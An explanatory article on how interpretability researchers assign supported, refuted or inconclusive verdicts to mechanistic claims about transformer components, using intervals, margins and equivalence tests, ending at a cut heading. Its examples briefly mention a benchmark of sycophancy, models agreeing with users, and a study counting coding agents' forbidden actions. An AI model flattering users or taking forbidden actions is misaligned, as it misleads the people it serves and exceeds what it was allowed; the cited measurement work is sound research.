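# Supported, refuted and inconclusive verdicts in interpretability research

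## What a mechanistic claim says and why it needs three verdicts

Mechanistic interpretability research studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Developers design the training process, but training determines a network's internal workings, and the network can perform well without anyone understanding them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes much of the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test those hypotheses.

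A mechanistic claim is a hypothesis that a specified part of a network does a specified job in producing some behaviour. After each test of the claim, a rule fixed before the data come in assigns it a verdict of supported, refuted or inconclusive. The field has no common procedure for reaching that verdict. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, observes that researchers repeatedly combine the same few methods without an agreed protocol for validating the results. Most attempts to supply one are preprints from 2026, often with a single author, so their conventions are proposals rather than settled practice.

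### The parts of a transformer and how researchers interfere with them

Most of these claims concern transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. For the model that it studies, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) writes the final state as an exact sum:

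final state = embedding + all attention updates + all MLP updates

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token position separately, while attention moves information between positions through several parallel heads. Each head assigns weights to the tokens up to the current position and brings over information from the ones with the highest weights. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

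Heads are convenient units because the architecture already separates them, but a network's concepts need not follow those boundaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which may be why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers of an activation (the values the network computes at some point on a given input). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called features. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) uses one on Google's Gemma 2 2B that rewrites activations of 2,304 numbers with an average of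 about 82 active features, out of about 16,000.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as its language, from the activations. A probe only reads the activations, so a researcher who wants to know whether the network uses that information has to change them. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a form of patching in which the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, where the behaviour occurs, and on a corrupted prompt, where it does not. The researcher then copies one internal state from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

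A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a whole task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a much-studied example, a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The circuit includes Name Mover Heads, which attend to the names earlier in the sentence and copy them to the output, and other heads that reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name.

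### Effects, null hypotheses and intervals

An ablation measures an effect, such as the drop in the probability of the right word, on a sample of prompts, and another sample would have given a slightly different number. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is exactly zero. To test it, a researcher calculates how often an effect at least as large as the observed one would occur if the null hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if that would happen, by convention, less than 5 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. Loosely, it is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data.

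In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) selected the five heads of GPT-2 small whose individual removal did the most damage on a word-copying task, then measured the damage again on 100 fresh examples. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, so it typically cut the word's probability by about a third. Huang then resampled the examples 2,000 times with replacement and recomputed the average each time. The middle 95 per cent of these averages ran from 0.353 to 0.474, far above zero.

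Whether a test rejects the null hypothesis depends on sample size as much as on the effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than eleven thousand paired trials, enough to detect a difference from chance far too small to matter. But *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can detect nothing, so its failure to find a difference is no evidence that there is none.

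### The ladder of claims

Suppose a researcher says that a certain attention head, call it head N, copies names. The head is invented, but the sentence is typical, and it can mean several things of very different strength. Huang arranges such claims on a ladder of five rungs. Applied to head N, from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Correlation: head N is more active on prompts that contain names.
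2. Decodability: a probe can tell from head N's output which name the prompt contained.
3. Intervention effect: removing head N makes the model worse at producing the right name.
4. Specific contribution: the removal harms name prompts in particular, beyond the general disruption that removing a head can cause.
5. Mechanistic role: head N finds a name earlier in the text and copies it to the output.

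Evidence for one level of mechanistic claim does not establish the next. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tended to be active together. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B, the grouping agreed with the heads' known types by 3.05 standard deviations more than random partitions of the data would produce. Yet removing the heads improved the model's predictions. Similarly, Quirke decoded a prompt's task family from selected heads of Qwen2.5-7B with 77 to 91 per cent accuracy, but warns that this does not show that the model uses the information.

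Huang's five heads are an example of an intervention effect that does not establish a specific contribution. Removing them damaged copying more than removing any of 1,000 random sets of five heads. But when Huang subtracted the damage that each removal did to arithmetic prompts, the difference was at least as large for about 8 per cent of the random sets as for the five heads, and for 27 per cent in a larger rerun.

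The strongest kind of claim is harder still to support. In Qwen, Quirke removed five heads and found damage of 1.875 nats on clock-arithmetic prompts, against at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt tokens repaired most of the damage. If that head carried the instruction "add", moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards the sum. The transplanted answer's score rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when both prompts asked for the same operation. The transplant had carried over the general context of the prompt, not addition specifically.

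Patching can also mislead because a patch can reproduce the right output through components that lie dormant in the unmodified model, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). A true account of a head's role may also be incomplete. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) confirmed from the weights of GPT-2 small that its name-mover heads copy names, and found that each also implements many other relations.

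Other papers use different levels. Shi and colleagues have six, while *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) borrows three from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes between a variable that is present, one that attribution traces to a few components, one whose patching changes the output, and one that the model causally uses. In all these schemes, finding information inside a network is weaker evidence than changing the network's behaviour by intervening on it.

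A verdict therefore applies to one rung, one test and one scope, meaning the model, task, data and intervention that the researcher used. In GPT-2 small, the claim that Huang's heads have an intervention effect is supported, but the claim that they make a specific contribution is not. When Huang ran the same procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of that model, the heads it selected easily passed the specificity comparison. "Attention heads specific to copying exist" would be a poor summary of either experiment.

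### Why pass and fail are not enough

To test the intervention-effect claim about head N, the researcher removes the head and counts how many answers change. The researcher decides beforehand that a drop in accuracy of less than 5 percentage points would be too small to matter for the claim. This smallest effect of interest is the margin. Three data sets could come back:

| Data set | Prompts | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Drop in accuracy | 95% interval |
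|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 81 | 1 | 20 points | 16 to 24 |
| Negligible | 400 | 10 | 6 | 1 point | −1 to 3 |
| Wide | 100 | 19 | 13 | 6 points | −5 to 17 |

The drop is d = (b − c)/n, where b is the number of answers lost, c is the number gained and n is the number of prompts. The interval is d ± 1.96 × √[((b + c)/n − d²)/n].

In the clear data set, the whole interval lies well above 5 points, so the claim is supported. In the negligible data set, the whole interval lies below 5. Head N may have some effect, but the data rule out one large enough for the claim, so the claim is refuted. This refutes only the claim about removal. *Interpretability in the Wild* found backup heads that take over when the Name Movers are removed, so head N could copy names even if removing it has no visible effect on accuracy. The wide data set is compatible with the removal having no effect, raising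 accuracy, or lowering it by 17 points, so the verdict is inconclusive.

A rule with only two outcomes must either pass or fail the claim on the data set with the wide interval. If the rule passes any claim whose estimated effect exceeds the margin, the claim passes because 6 is greater than 5, and the researcher announces a name-copying head on data that are also consistent with an idle one. If the rule requires an interval that excludes zero, the claim fails and gets the same verdict as the negligible result, although the head may matter a great deal. Both verdicts are wrong, and both discourage the researcher from running more prompts, which is the obvious remedy.

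Real data follow the same pattern. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. The paper studies behaviour rather than components, but the statistics are the same. One contrast was 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen3-4B, with free-form answers to 196 items, the data showed it was within 4.5 points of zero, the bound set in advance. With multiple-choice questions and fewer items, the same model gave a bound of 15.2 points, and the paper calls the result unresolved.

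Two-valued rules have a serious argument behind them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) defends numerical bars that researchers set before the analysis, because an author whose claim misses such a bar cannot quietly retreat to a weaker claim. This improves on the loose descriptions of what heads do that fill the field, but a bar alone takes no account of precision. Xu's rule is also pass or fail. Removing five heads from the model OLMo 1B raised its prediction loss by 1.85, against an average of 0.60 for random heads. This put the candidate heads 1.83 standard deviations above the random ones, just above Xu's floor of 1.8, but the spread was estimated from only five random draws. On the two other measures, the heads stood 1.97 and 2.68 standard deviations out. The rule gives this result the same "pass" as one in the model Pythia 1B that reached 52.5 on one measure.

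Researchers could use an "inconclusive" verdict to avoid reporting a failure. They can prevent this by defining in advance what would refute a claim as well as what would support it. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a pre-registration from outside interpretability, counts an effect smaller than three percentage points as a failure, even if it is in the predicted direction. It reserves "inconclusive" for results that fall between its stated conditions for success and failure.

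### The words authors use

Few papers use the exact words supported, refuted and inconclusive. *LawKAN* (2026), a paper on network architecture, logs 130 predictions. It lists 29 as refuted and separately marks those that missed their threshold even though the effect was in the predicted direction. The most common terms correspond to the three verdicts as follows.

| Term | Used by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
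| Corroborated | Richards | Supported |
| Falsified | Richards; *Free Energy Heuristics* | Refuted |
| Confirmed null | *Are You Sure You're Sure?* | Refuted, if the claim was that an effect exists |
| Not established | Eftekharizadeh | Inconclusive |
| Threshold not met, direction holds | *LawKAN* | Inconclusive, unless the interval lies wholly below the margin |
| Undefined | Richards | Inconclusive: the planned comparison could not go ahead |

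Richards calls a prediction "falsified" whenever the whole interval lies below the threshold, so the word can mean that the effect is negligible or that it is reversed. The prediction about Gemma failed because the effect was reversed. Richards expected the measured quantity to be larger on meaningful directions, but it was smaller there, with an interval entirely below zero.

"Not established" is much weaker. Eftekharizadeh uses it when an intervention fails its control, and limits the conclusion to that intervention at that site and strength, on that measure. The model may still use the variable in a way the experiment did not test.

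The same word can also change meaning between papers. *Natural Ungrokking* calls one of its analyses "corroboration" to mark it as weaker than confirmatory evidence, because the measure was defined after the main results were known. Richards uses "corroborated" as the full verdict. "Null" is also ambiguous. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns readers to treat a result called null as inconclusive when the data do not rule out effects large enough to matter.

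NOT_SUPPORTED is the hardest label to translate. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) uses it for a valid run in which at least one criterion for support failed. Both the negligible and the wide data set for head N would receive this label, and they can be distinguished only by the interval.

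## How an interval and a margin give a verdict

Three numbers separate the negligible data set for head N from the wide one: the estimated effect d, its standard error SE, and the margin Δ. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect over many repetitions of the experiment. In large samples the 95 per cent interval runs from L = d − 1.96 × SE to U = d + 1.96 × SE. The claim that removing head N lowers accuracy by at least Δ is then:

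- supported if L is above Δ
- refuted if U is below Δ
- inconclusive if Δ lies between L and U

The interval's coverage limits how often this rule gives a wrong verdict. If the true effect is Δ or more and the rule returns "refuted", then U must lie below the true effect. With a 95 per cent interval, that happens in about 2.5 per cent of experiments. The same argument applies to false support. A small sample widens the interval, which makes inconclusive verdicts more common but does not increase the rate of wrong ones.

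A researcher may instead claim that removing head N changes accuracy by at least Δ in either direction. An interval refutes this claim only if it lies entirely inside the equivalence band from −Δ to Δ. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −20 to −8 for the drop in accuracy means that accuracy rose. It refutes the claim that removal lowers accuracy but supports the claim that removal changes it, so the claim has to state its direction before a researcher can apply the rule.

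The inconclusive verdict is nearly as old as the modern theory of testing. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who built that theory around error rates, wrote in 1933 that a researcher may accept a hypothesis, reject it or "remain in doubt". In everyday practice, researchers kept only two outcomes, reject and fail to reject. Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues (2023), in *REACT to NHST*, quote another passage, in which Neyman says a failure to reject may count in the hypothesis's favour only if the test had a large probability, say 95 per cent, of detecting an appreciable error in the hypothesis. Statisticians call that probability the test's power.

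Even when a test has high power, however, a non-significant result may not justify a verdict of "no effect". If a test has 95 per cent power to detect an effect of size Δ, then Δ is about 3.6 standard errors. With an estimate of 1.9 standard errors, the test does not reject zero, and Neyman's criterion favours "no effect". But the estimate is closer to Δ than to zero, and the interval extends to 3.9 standard errors, beyond the margin Δ. The interval rule gives "inconclusive", which describes these data better.

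### Tests that use the margin

A minimum-effect test moves the null hypothesis from zero to the margin. It asks whether the data are compatible with a true effect of Δ or less, and rejects that at the 5 per cent level if

(d − Δ) / SE > 1.645

In the clear data set for head N, this ratio is (20 − 5)/2.03, or 7.4, so removing the head causes a drop of more than 5 points. In the wide data set, the ratio is (6 − 5)/5.6, or about 0.2, so the estimate exceeds the margin by much less than its uncertainty.

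Refuting an effect in either direction takes the opposite null hypothesis, that the true effect lies outside the band. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST:

T₁ = (d + Δ) / SE and T₂ = (d − Δ) / SE

The researcher declares the effect negligible if T₁ is above 1.645 and T₂ is below −1.645. In the negligible data set, where d and SE are both 1 point, T₁ is 6 and T₂ is −4, so both tests pass. For small samples, Campbell and Gustafson (2017), in *Conditional Equivalence Testing*, replace 1.645 with the matching value of the t distribution. They use SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) for two independent groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ with a pooled standard deviation s.

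Passing both tests at the 5 per cent level is the same as having a 90 per cent interval entirely inside the band. Most papers report 95 per cent intervals, but a 90 per cent interval is enough to keep the risk of wrongly declaring an effect negligible at 5 per cent. This is because the true effect cannot be below −Δ and above Δ at once, so only one of the two tests can go wrong. Requiring the 95 per cent interval to fit inside the band lowers the risk to 2.5 per cent. Either choice is defensible, but the verdict on a result near the edge of the band can depend on which interval is used.

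Many statisticians call the band a region of practical equivalence. In the Bayesian version, which the psychologist John Kruschke popularised, the researcher compares it with the range of values that have 95 per cent of the probability after the data are in. Izbicki and colleagues do the same with a confidence interval C:

- accept that the effect is negligible if C lies entirely inside [−Δ, Δ]
- reject that if C lies entirely outside [−Δ, Δ]
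- remain agnostic otherwise

An interval cannot lie both entirely inside the band and entirely outside it, so the rule cannot return two verdicts. Accepting that an effect is negligible refutes a mechanistic claim that requires the effect. Izbicki and colleagues apply the rule to cognitive test scores from healthy people, patients with mild cognitive impairment and patients with Alzheimer's disease, adding patients one at a time and recomputing the intervals. At first, all three comparisons between groups were inconclusive. With more data, the results showed a meaningful difference between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, and practical equivalence between mildly impaired patients and healthy people. The comparison between Alzheimer's patients and mildly impaired patients remained inconclusive.

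The second-generation p-value, which the biostatistician Jeffrey Blume and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns the same comparison into a number. If I is the interval, B is the band, and vertical bars stand for length, it is

p = (|I ∩ B| / |I|) × max(|I| / (2|B|), 1)

The first factor is the share of the interval that lies inside the band. The second factor changes p only when the interval is more than twice as wide as the band. It then keeps p near one half, so that a very imprecise experiment does not get a low value merely because its interval extends past both ends of the band. The clear data set scores 0 because its interval lies entirely outside the band, and the negligible one scores 1 because its interval lies entirely inside. The wide interval is 22 points long and covers the whole 10-point band, so its score is (10/22) × (22/20), or one half.

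Campbell and Gustafson's procedure first runs an ordinary test against zero and declares a positive result if the interval excludes zero. Otherwise it runs the two one-sided tests, which give a negative result if they pass and an inconclusive one if they fail. This fixed order guarantees one verdict per data set, but a larger sample can turn a negative verdict positive even when the estimate stays the same. Suppose two groups differ by a quarter of a standard deviation in the sample, and the margin is half a standard deviation. The verdict is negative with 150 observations in total and positive with about 250, although the larger sample excludes a meaningful effect more firmly.

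Campbell and Gustafson acknowledge this, calling such a positive result "significant yet not meaningful" and recommending that researchers always report the interval with the label. That may be enough for their purpose, which is to help journals publish more null results. But the approach is a poor fit for a mechanistic claim with a margin, because such a claim means that the effect is large enough to matter, and a tiny effect should not pass.

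### How sample size limits the verdicts

Suppose a researcher runs n prompts with and without a component and records the difference for each prompt. If these differences have a standard deviation σ, then SE = σ/√n. For the two one-sided tests to pass, the estimate must lie within Δ − z(1−α) × SE of zero, where z(1−α) is 1.645 at the 5 per cent level. If the true effect is zero, this happens with probability 1 − β when that distance equals z(1−β/2) × SE. Solving for n gives

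n ≈ (z(1−α) + z(1−β/2))² × σ² / Δ²

With σ = 1, a margin of Δ = 0.2, α = 0.05 and 90 per cent power, both z values are 1.645 and the researcher needs 271 pairs. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises that to 1,083, about four times as many. If the margin stays at 0.2 but the 95 per cent interval must fit inside the band, the researcher needs 325 pairs.

Those figures assume a true effect of exactly zero, which is the easiest case. If the true effect is half the margin, the researcher needs about 857 pairs for the same chance of declaring it negligible. If it equals the margin, no sample is large enough. For a supported verdict, the researcher needs about 215 pairs to have 90 per cent power in the minimum-effect test when the true effect is twice the margin.

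The number of prompts a researcher needs depends as much on the variability of the outcome as on the margin. In the wide data set for head N, removing the head changed whether the answer was right on 32 of 100 prompts. At that rate, a researcher would need nearly 1,400 prompts to have a 90 per cent chance of showing that an effect that is truly zero lies within 5 points of zero. In the negligible data set, removal changed only 4 per cent of answers, and at that rate about 170 prompts would be enough.

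A study that is too small cannot refute a claim, whatever its estimate. Even an estimate of exactly zero has an interval around it, and the study refutes the claim only if the whole interval fits inside the band. With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.2, this takes at least 68 pairs. Campbell and Gustafson give a similar limit for two groups of equal size. If the margin is half the observed standard deviation and the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is set at 10 per cent, a negative verdict is impossible with 26 or fewer observations in total.

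*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows the limit in practice. The study tested whether a one-page file of written rules changes how four commercial coding agents behave, for example whether they send requests that the rules forbid. For differences between two rates, Dhuri set a band of 10 percentage points either side of zero. When neither condition has a forbidden action in n runs per condition, the interval that Dhuri used extends 3.84/(n + 3.84) either side of zero. With the 15 runs per condition completed, that is 20.4 points, about twice as far as the band. The interval fits inside the band only when n is at least 35. Dhuri had planned only 20 runs per condition, so even the full study could not have refuted these hypotheses.

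An interval can also be too narrow to trust. Dhuri's main hypothesis was that the file would reduce bugs of certain kinds, but the agents wrote no such bugs with or without it, so all 56 pairs were tied at zero. Dhuri calculated intervals by resampling the data, and resampling zeros yields only zeros. The interval therefore ran from 0 to 0, which fits inside any band. Dhuri's rule correctly treats such an interval as inconclusive, because there were no bugs of these kinds for the file to reduce.

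### Three published rules

Dhuri fixed the verdict rules for nine hypotheses before the experiment. A hypothesis is supported if the 95 per cent interval excludes the null value in the predicted direction, refuted if the interval lies inside the equivalence band, and inconclusive otherwise. A hypothesis with fewer than 20 observations gets no verdict.

The conditions for "supported" and "refuted" use different reference points, zero and the margin, so both can hold at once. For example, a hypothesis might predict an increase, with a margin of ±0.10 and an interval from 0.01 to 0.05. The interval excludes zero in the predicted direction, so the hypothesis is supported, but it also lies within the margin, so the hypothesis is refuted. Dhuri reports the labels that the analysis code produced but does not say which condition takes precedence. Dhuri deposited the code before the run, so that choice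 was not made after seeing the results, but readers cannot tell from the paper what it was.

The conflict can arise only if the interval is narrower than Δ, because it has to fit between zero and the margin. That takes a large study, with at least 385 pairs when σ = 1 and Δ = 0.2. With 1,083 pairs and a true effect of half the margin, about four in five experiments would produce an interval that lies entirely between zero and the margin.

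One result in Dhuri's data nearly met the conditions for two verdicts. Dhuri tested the hypothesis that the rules file makes a series of tasks more expensive. For the agent Claude Code, the file added 0.030 dollars, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.059 and a band of 0.078. The code labelled this "no difference beyond the band", but if the lower limit had been a tenth of a cent higher, the interval would also have met the condition for support.

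The same study has an inconclusive result that could be mistaken for a clear one. Dhuri predicted that the file would lower the agents' pass rate on hidden tests by no more than 5 points. The estimated drop was 7.7 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 13.4. The file very probably did some harm, but the interval includes drops both below and above the 5-point limit, so Dhuri called the result inconclusive. One agent, Codex CLI, accounted for nearly all of the drop. Without it, the estimate was 1.3 points and the interval lay entirely within the limit.

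A verdict also depends on how the researcher calculates the interval. Dhuri expected the agents to follow the file less closely as a task went on, so that they would add more suspected bugs per 100 lines of code in the third step than in the first. The increase was 2.18. Resampling pairs one by one gave an interval from 0.11 to 4.93, which would have supported the hypothesis. Resampling whole repositories, which accounts for several agents working on the same code, gave an interval from −0.08 to 4.96. Dhuri had specified in advance that the second method would decide the verdict, so the verdict was inconclusive.

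*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system in which AI agents look for patterns in another model's errors, propose explanations, test them and try repairs. An explanation is supported only if the test followed its protocol and the effect has the predicted direction, reaches a minimum size fixed in advance, and still holds after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The correction is needed because, when many hypotheses are tested, some will pass by luck. An explanation is refuted "when the evidence contradicts the prediction" and inconclusive otherwise.

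Liu and colleagues do not define contradiction with a band or an interval. A clear effect in the wrong direction presumably counts as a contradiction, but a precise estimate close to zero is harder to classify. Such an estimate rules out the minimum effect, so on the reasoning above it should refute the explanation, but a user could equally read the rule as making the verdict inconclusive. Under the second reading, an explanation whose true effect is zero would be nearly impossible to refute.

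EvalRx does return inconclusive verdicts, though. It proposed three explanations for a small Gemma model's errors on an audio benchmark, refuted one and found the other two inconclusive. A repair based on those two still raised accuracy on unseen cases from 43.0 to 60.2 per cent, and Liu and colleagues report that it works for unknown reasons. They tested explanations on the same cases used to propose them, because in pilot runs few explanations reached "supported" on the smaller sets of unseen cases. A "supported" verdict from EvalRx is therefore weaker than the list of conditions suggests.

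Richards uses the first rule in this section, with a single threshold. That rule cannot give two verdicts for the same result, and it correctly counts a precise estimate near zero against the prediction. Its weakness is that "falsified" can mean either a reversed effect or a negligible one.

The table below applies the rules to six intervals, assuming a predicted increase and a margin of 0.10. It omits EvalRx because EvalRx's condition for refutation is not specific enough to apply.

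| 95% interval | Single threshold (Richards) | Zero and band (Dhuri) | Band only (Izbicki and colleagues) | Zero first, then band (Campbell and Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.20 | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 0.02 to 0.18 | Inconclusive | Supported | Inconclusive | Supported |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | Refuted | Supported and refuted | Refuted | Supported |
| −0.04 to 0.04 | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
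| −0.05 to 0.15 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| −0.20 to −0.12 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Effect in the wrong direction | Effect in the wrong direction |

The rules agree when the effect is clearly large, clearly negligible or very uncertain. They disagree about effects that are real but possibly small, and about reversals. Dhuri's general rule leaves a strong reversal inconclusive because it lies outside the band, although the separate registration lists a refuting condition for each hypothesis, which may cover this case. For mechanistic claims, the rules that use only the margin are better because under them an effect too small to matter can never pass.

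### The holonomy study

Richards's experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows how one interval can give three verdicts on three similar claims. It measured holonomy, which is the rotation of a pair of reference directions after they are carried around a small loop on a surface. The rotation is zero if the surface is flat. Richards drew loops in two-dimensional planes through the model's activation space and measured how much the step from layer 12 to layer 13 curves those planes. Dividing the rotation by the loop's area makes loops of different sizes comparable. In a later check on four activations, doubling or halving the radius changed the rotation almost exactly in proportion to the area.

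To test whether holonomy is larger on meaningful directions, Richards took 390 passages from Wikipedia, cut each to 64 tokens and recorded the activation at the last one. At each of these base points he built three planes:

- an active-feature plane, from two sparse-autoencoder features that were strongly active there
- a mixed-feature plane, from one active and one inactive feature
- a random plane, from two random directions

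He measured each plane at two magnitudes (how far the activation extends into the plane), which gave 390 × 3 × 2 = 2,340 measurements. The main comparison was between active-feature and mixed-feature planes at the same base point.

Richards compared logarithms, so differences represent ratios. He decided in advance that the smallest increase that matters is 25 per cent, which sets the threshold at log 1.25 = 0.2231. The measured difference was −0.294, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Active-feature planes therefore had about a quarter less holonomy, although the prediction was that they would have more. The whole interval lies far below 0.2231, and Richards called the prediction falsified. Every rule that uses the margin in the predicted direction would give the same verdict.

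The paper's introduction makes a further claim, that active-feature planes carried "materially less" holonomy. The threshold for this claim is on the other side of zero, at −0.2231, which is equivalent to a 20 per cent reduction. The interval contains this threshold, and the data are compatible with a reduction of anything from 14 to 36 per cent, so the claim of a materially large reversal is inconclusive by Richards's own rule. The estimate is just under one standard error beyond the threshold. The second-generation p-value is about a quarter, which is the share of the interval that lies inside the band of negligible effects.

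Richards reports six versions of this comparison. All six estimates are beyond −0.2231, which he takes as a sign that the reversal is robust. He is right about its direction, since all six intervals exclude zero. But five of the six intervals contain −0.2231, so they leave open whether the reversal is large. The sixth runs from −0.424 to −0.235 and comes from a secondary model that also includes the random planes. A researcher who chose that model after seeing the results could call the large reversal supported. Richards had designated a different analysis as primary, and in that analysis the large reversal is inconclusive.

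The second prediction was that holonomy rises with magnitude. The effect was −0.094, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.227 to 0.039. Richards called this prediction falsified too, since the whole interval lies below 0.2231. He also concludes that magnitude has no material effect in either direction, which requires the interval to lie between −0.2231 and 0.2231. The 95 per cent interval extends slightly too low, to −0.2268. The two one-sided tests use the 90 per cent interval, which runs from about −0.205 to 0.018 and lies within the band. The conclusion therefore holds narrowly at the usual 5 per cent level, but fails under the stricter convention of using the 95 per cent interval.

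| Claim | Interval | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-feature planes have at least 25% more holonomy | −0.440 to −0.149 | 0.2231 | Refuted |
| Active-feature planes have less holonomy | −0.440 to −0.149 | 0 | Supported |
| Active-feature planes have at least 20% less holonomy | −0.440 to −0.149 | −0.2231 | Inconclusive |
| Higher magnitude raises holonomy by at least 25% | −0.227 to 0.039 | 0.2231 | Refuted |
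| Magnitude has no material effect in either direction | −0.205 to 0.018 (90%) | −0.2231 and 0.2231 | Supported; inconclusive with the 95% interval |

Richards fixed only the verdicts in the first and fourth rows in advance. The other verdicts come from applying the same arithmetic to claims that the paper makes or suggests.

Richards chose a sample size that would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect the size of the threshold, but the chance of corroborating such an effect was much lower. Detecting an effect normally means distinguishing it from zero, while "corroborated" requires the whole interval to be above the threshold. If the true effect were exactly at the threshold of 0.2231, that would happen in only 2.5 per cent of experiments. At the study's precision, the true effect would have had to be about 0.46, a 59 per cent increase, for a 90 per cent chance of corroboration.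 This didn't affect the verdict here because the effect went the other way, but a true increase of 30 per cent would probably have been inconclusive.

The verdict also does not explain the reversal. The two kinds of plane differed in how active their features were, as well as in meaning. Richards had picked strongly active features for the active-feature planes, while each mixed plane contained a feature that the model was not using at that point. In a check after the main analysis, a measure of distortion in the loop procedure accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane. Richards therefore limits the conclusion to this construction in this model and does not claim that meaning reduces holonomy. The study also measured geometry, not behaviour, so even a corroborated prediction would have supported only a claim near the bottom of the ladder of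 claims.

### The fourth verdict

Richards gave the verdict "undefined" to his third prediction, that holonomy rises from random planes to mixed-feature planes to active-feature planes. To keep magnitude from distorting the comparison, he had planned to compare planes only at magnitudes that all three kinds naturally reach. Active-feature and mixed-feature planes overlapped enough for this, but random planes had much lower magnitudes, so there was no adequate range common to all three. Adjusting the random planes to the others' magnitudes would have required extrapolating beyond their observed range. Richards had planned that, in this case, the comparison of two kinds would go ahead and the ordering of three would get no verdict.

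Richards still reports the numbers for random planes, but only as description. At the lower magnitude, random planes had more holonomy than mixed-feature planes, by 0.190 with an interval from 0.040 to 0.340. At the higher magnitude, the two had about the same. The lower-magnitude result is the opposite of the predicted order, but it doesn't count as a further falsification because the comparison wasn't fair.

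A researcher should respond differently to "undefined" and "inconclusive" results. After an inconclusive result, the researcher can collect more data, and the interval will shrink until it clears the threshold, unless the true effect is very close to it. After an undefined result, such as the one for the third prediction, the researcher has to change the design, for instance by finding a control plane that naturally reaches the same magnitudes. More passages from Wikipedia would not have helped, because random planes would have had low magnitudes there too. Dhuri's "no verdict" for comparisons with fewer than 20 runs is closer to "inconclusive", since more runs would resolve it. If a rule has only three labels, the undefined case has to go under "inconclusive", and the researcher should then report that the comparison was not possible.

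## Setting the failure conditions before the data

Richards had planned what to do if the three kinds of plane did not overlap, so when he called his third prediction undefined, he did not seem to be avoiding a bad result. A failure condition protects the whole test in the same way. Before collecting the data, the researcher writes down which observation would count against the claim, precisely enough that someone else could reach the same verdict from the results.

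"Removing head N should hurt name completion" is not precise enough. It leaves open the prompts, the size of the drop and the kind of removal, so a researcher could present almost any outcome as a success. A usable plan looks more like this:

| Item | Entry for head N |
|---|---|
| Claim | Removing head N lowers accuracy at completing names by at least 5 percentage points |
| Model | GPT-2 small, identified by the hash (digital fingerprint) of its weights file |
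| Data | 200 prompts for choosing the head, 420 new ones for the test |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output at the last token with its average over the first 200 prompts |
| Metric | Share of prompts on which the right name scores higher than the wrong one |
| Margin | 5 points |
| Control | The same replacement on 20 heads drawn at random |
| Sample size | 420 prompts, for a 90 per cent chance of refuting the claim if the true effect is zero and removal changes 10 per cent of answers |
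| Validity gate | The unmodified model gets at least 90 per cent of the prompts right |
| Conclusions | One sentence each for supported, refuted, inconclusive and a failed gate |

The test needs its own prompts because some of the damage done by the most damaging of the 144 heads on the first set will be due to chance.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for a neighbouring field, where language models replace human participants. In it, researchers state the exact model version, the exact prompts and a rule for unusable answers, and they report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. For head N, that history would include the other tasks, metrics and kinds of ablation the researcher tried and dropped.

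The analysis code also has to be able to produce every conclusion in the plan. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, checked 299 decision rules from the project's own registrations against all the labels its code could output. For two rules in a completed study, the code could output neither of the registered outcomes. Pinto then wrote the missing code and both predictions came true, but does not count this as a blind test because the data were already known. A researcher can catch such gaps by running the analysis on invented data first. For head N, the clear, negligible and wide data sets would be enough.

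### Predictions that rival explanations do not share

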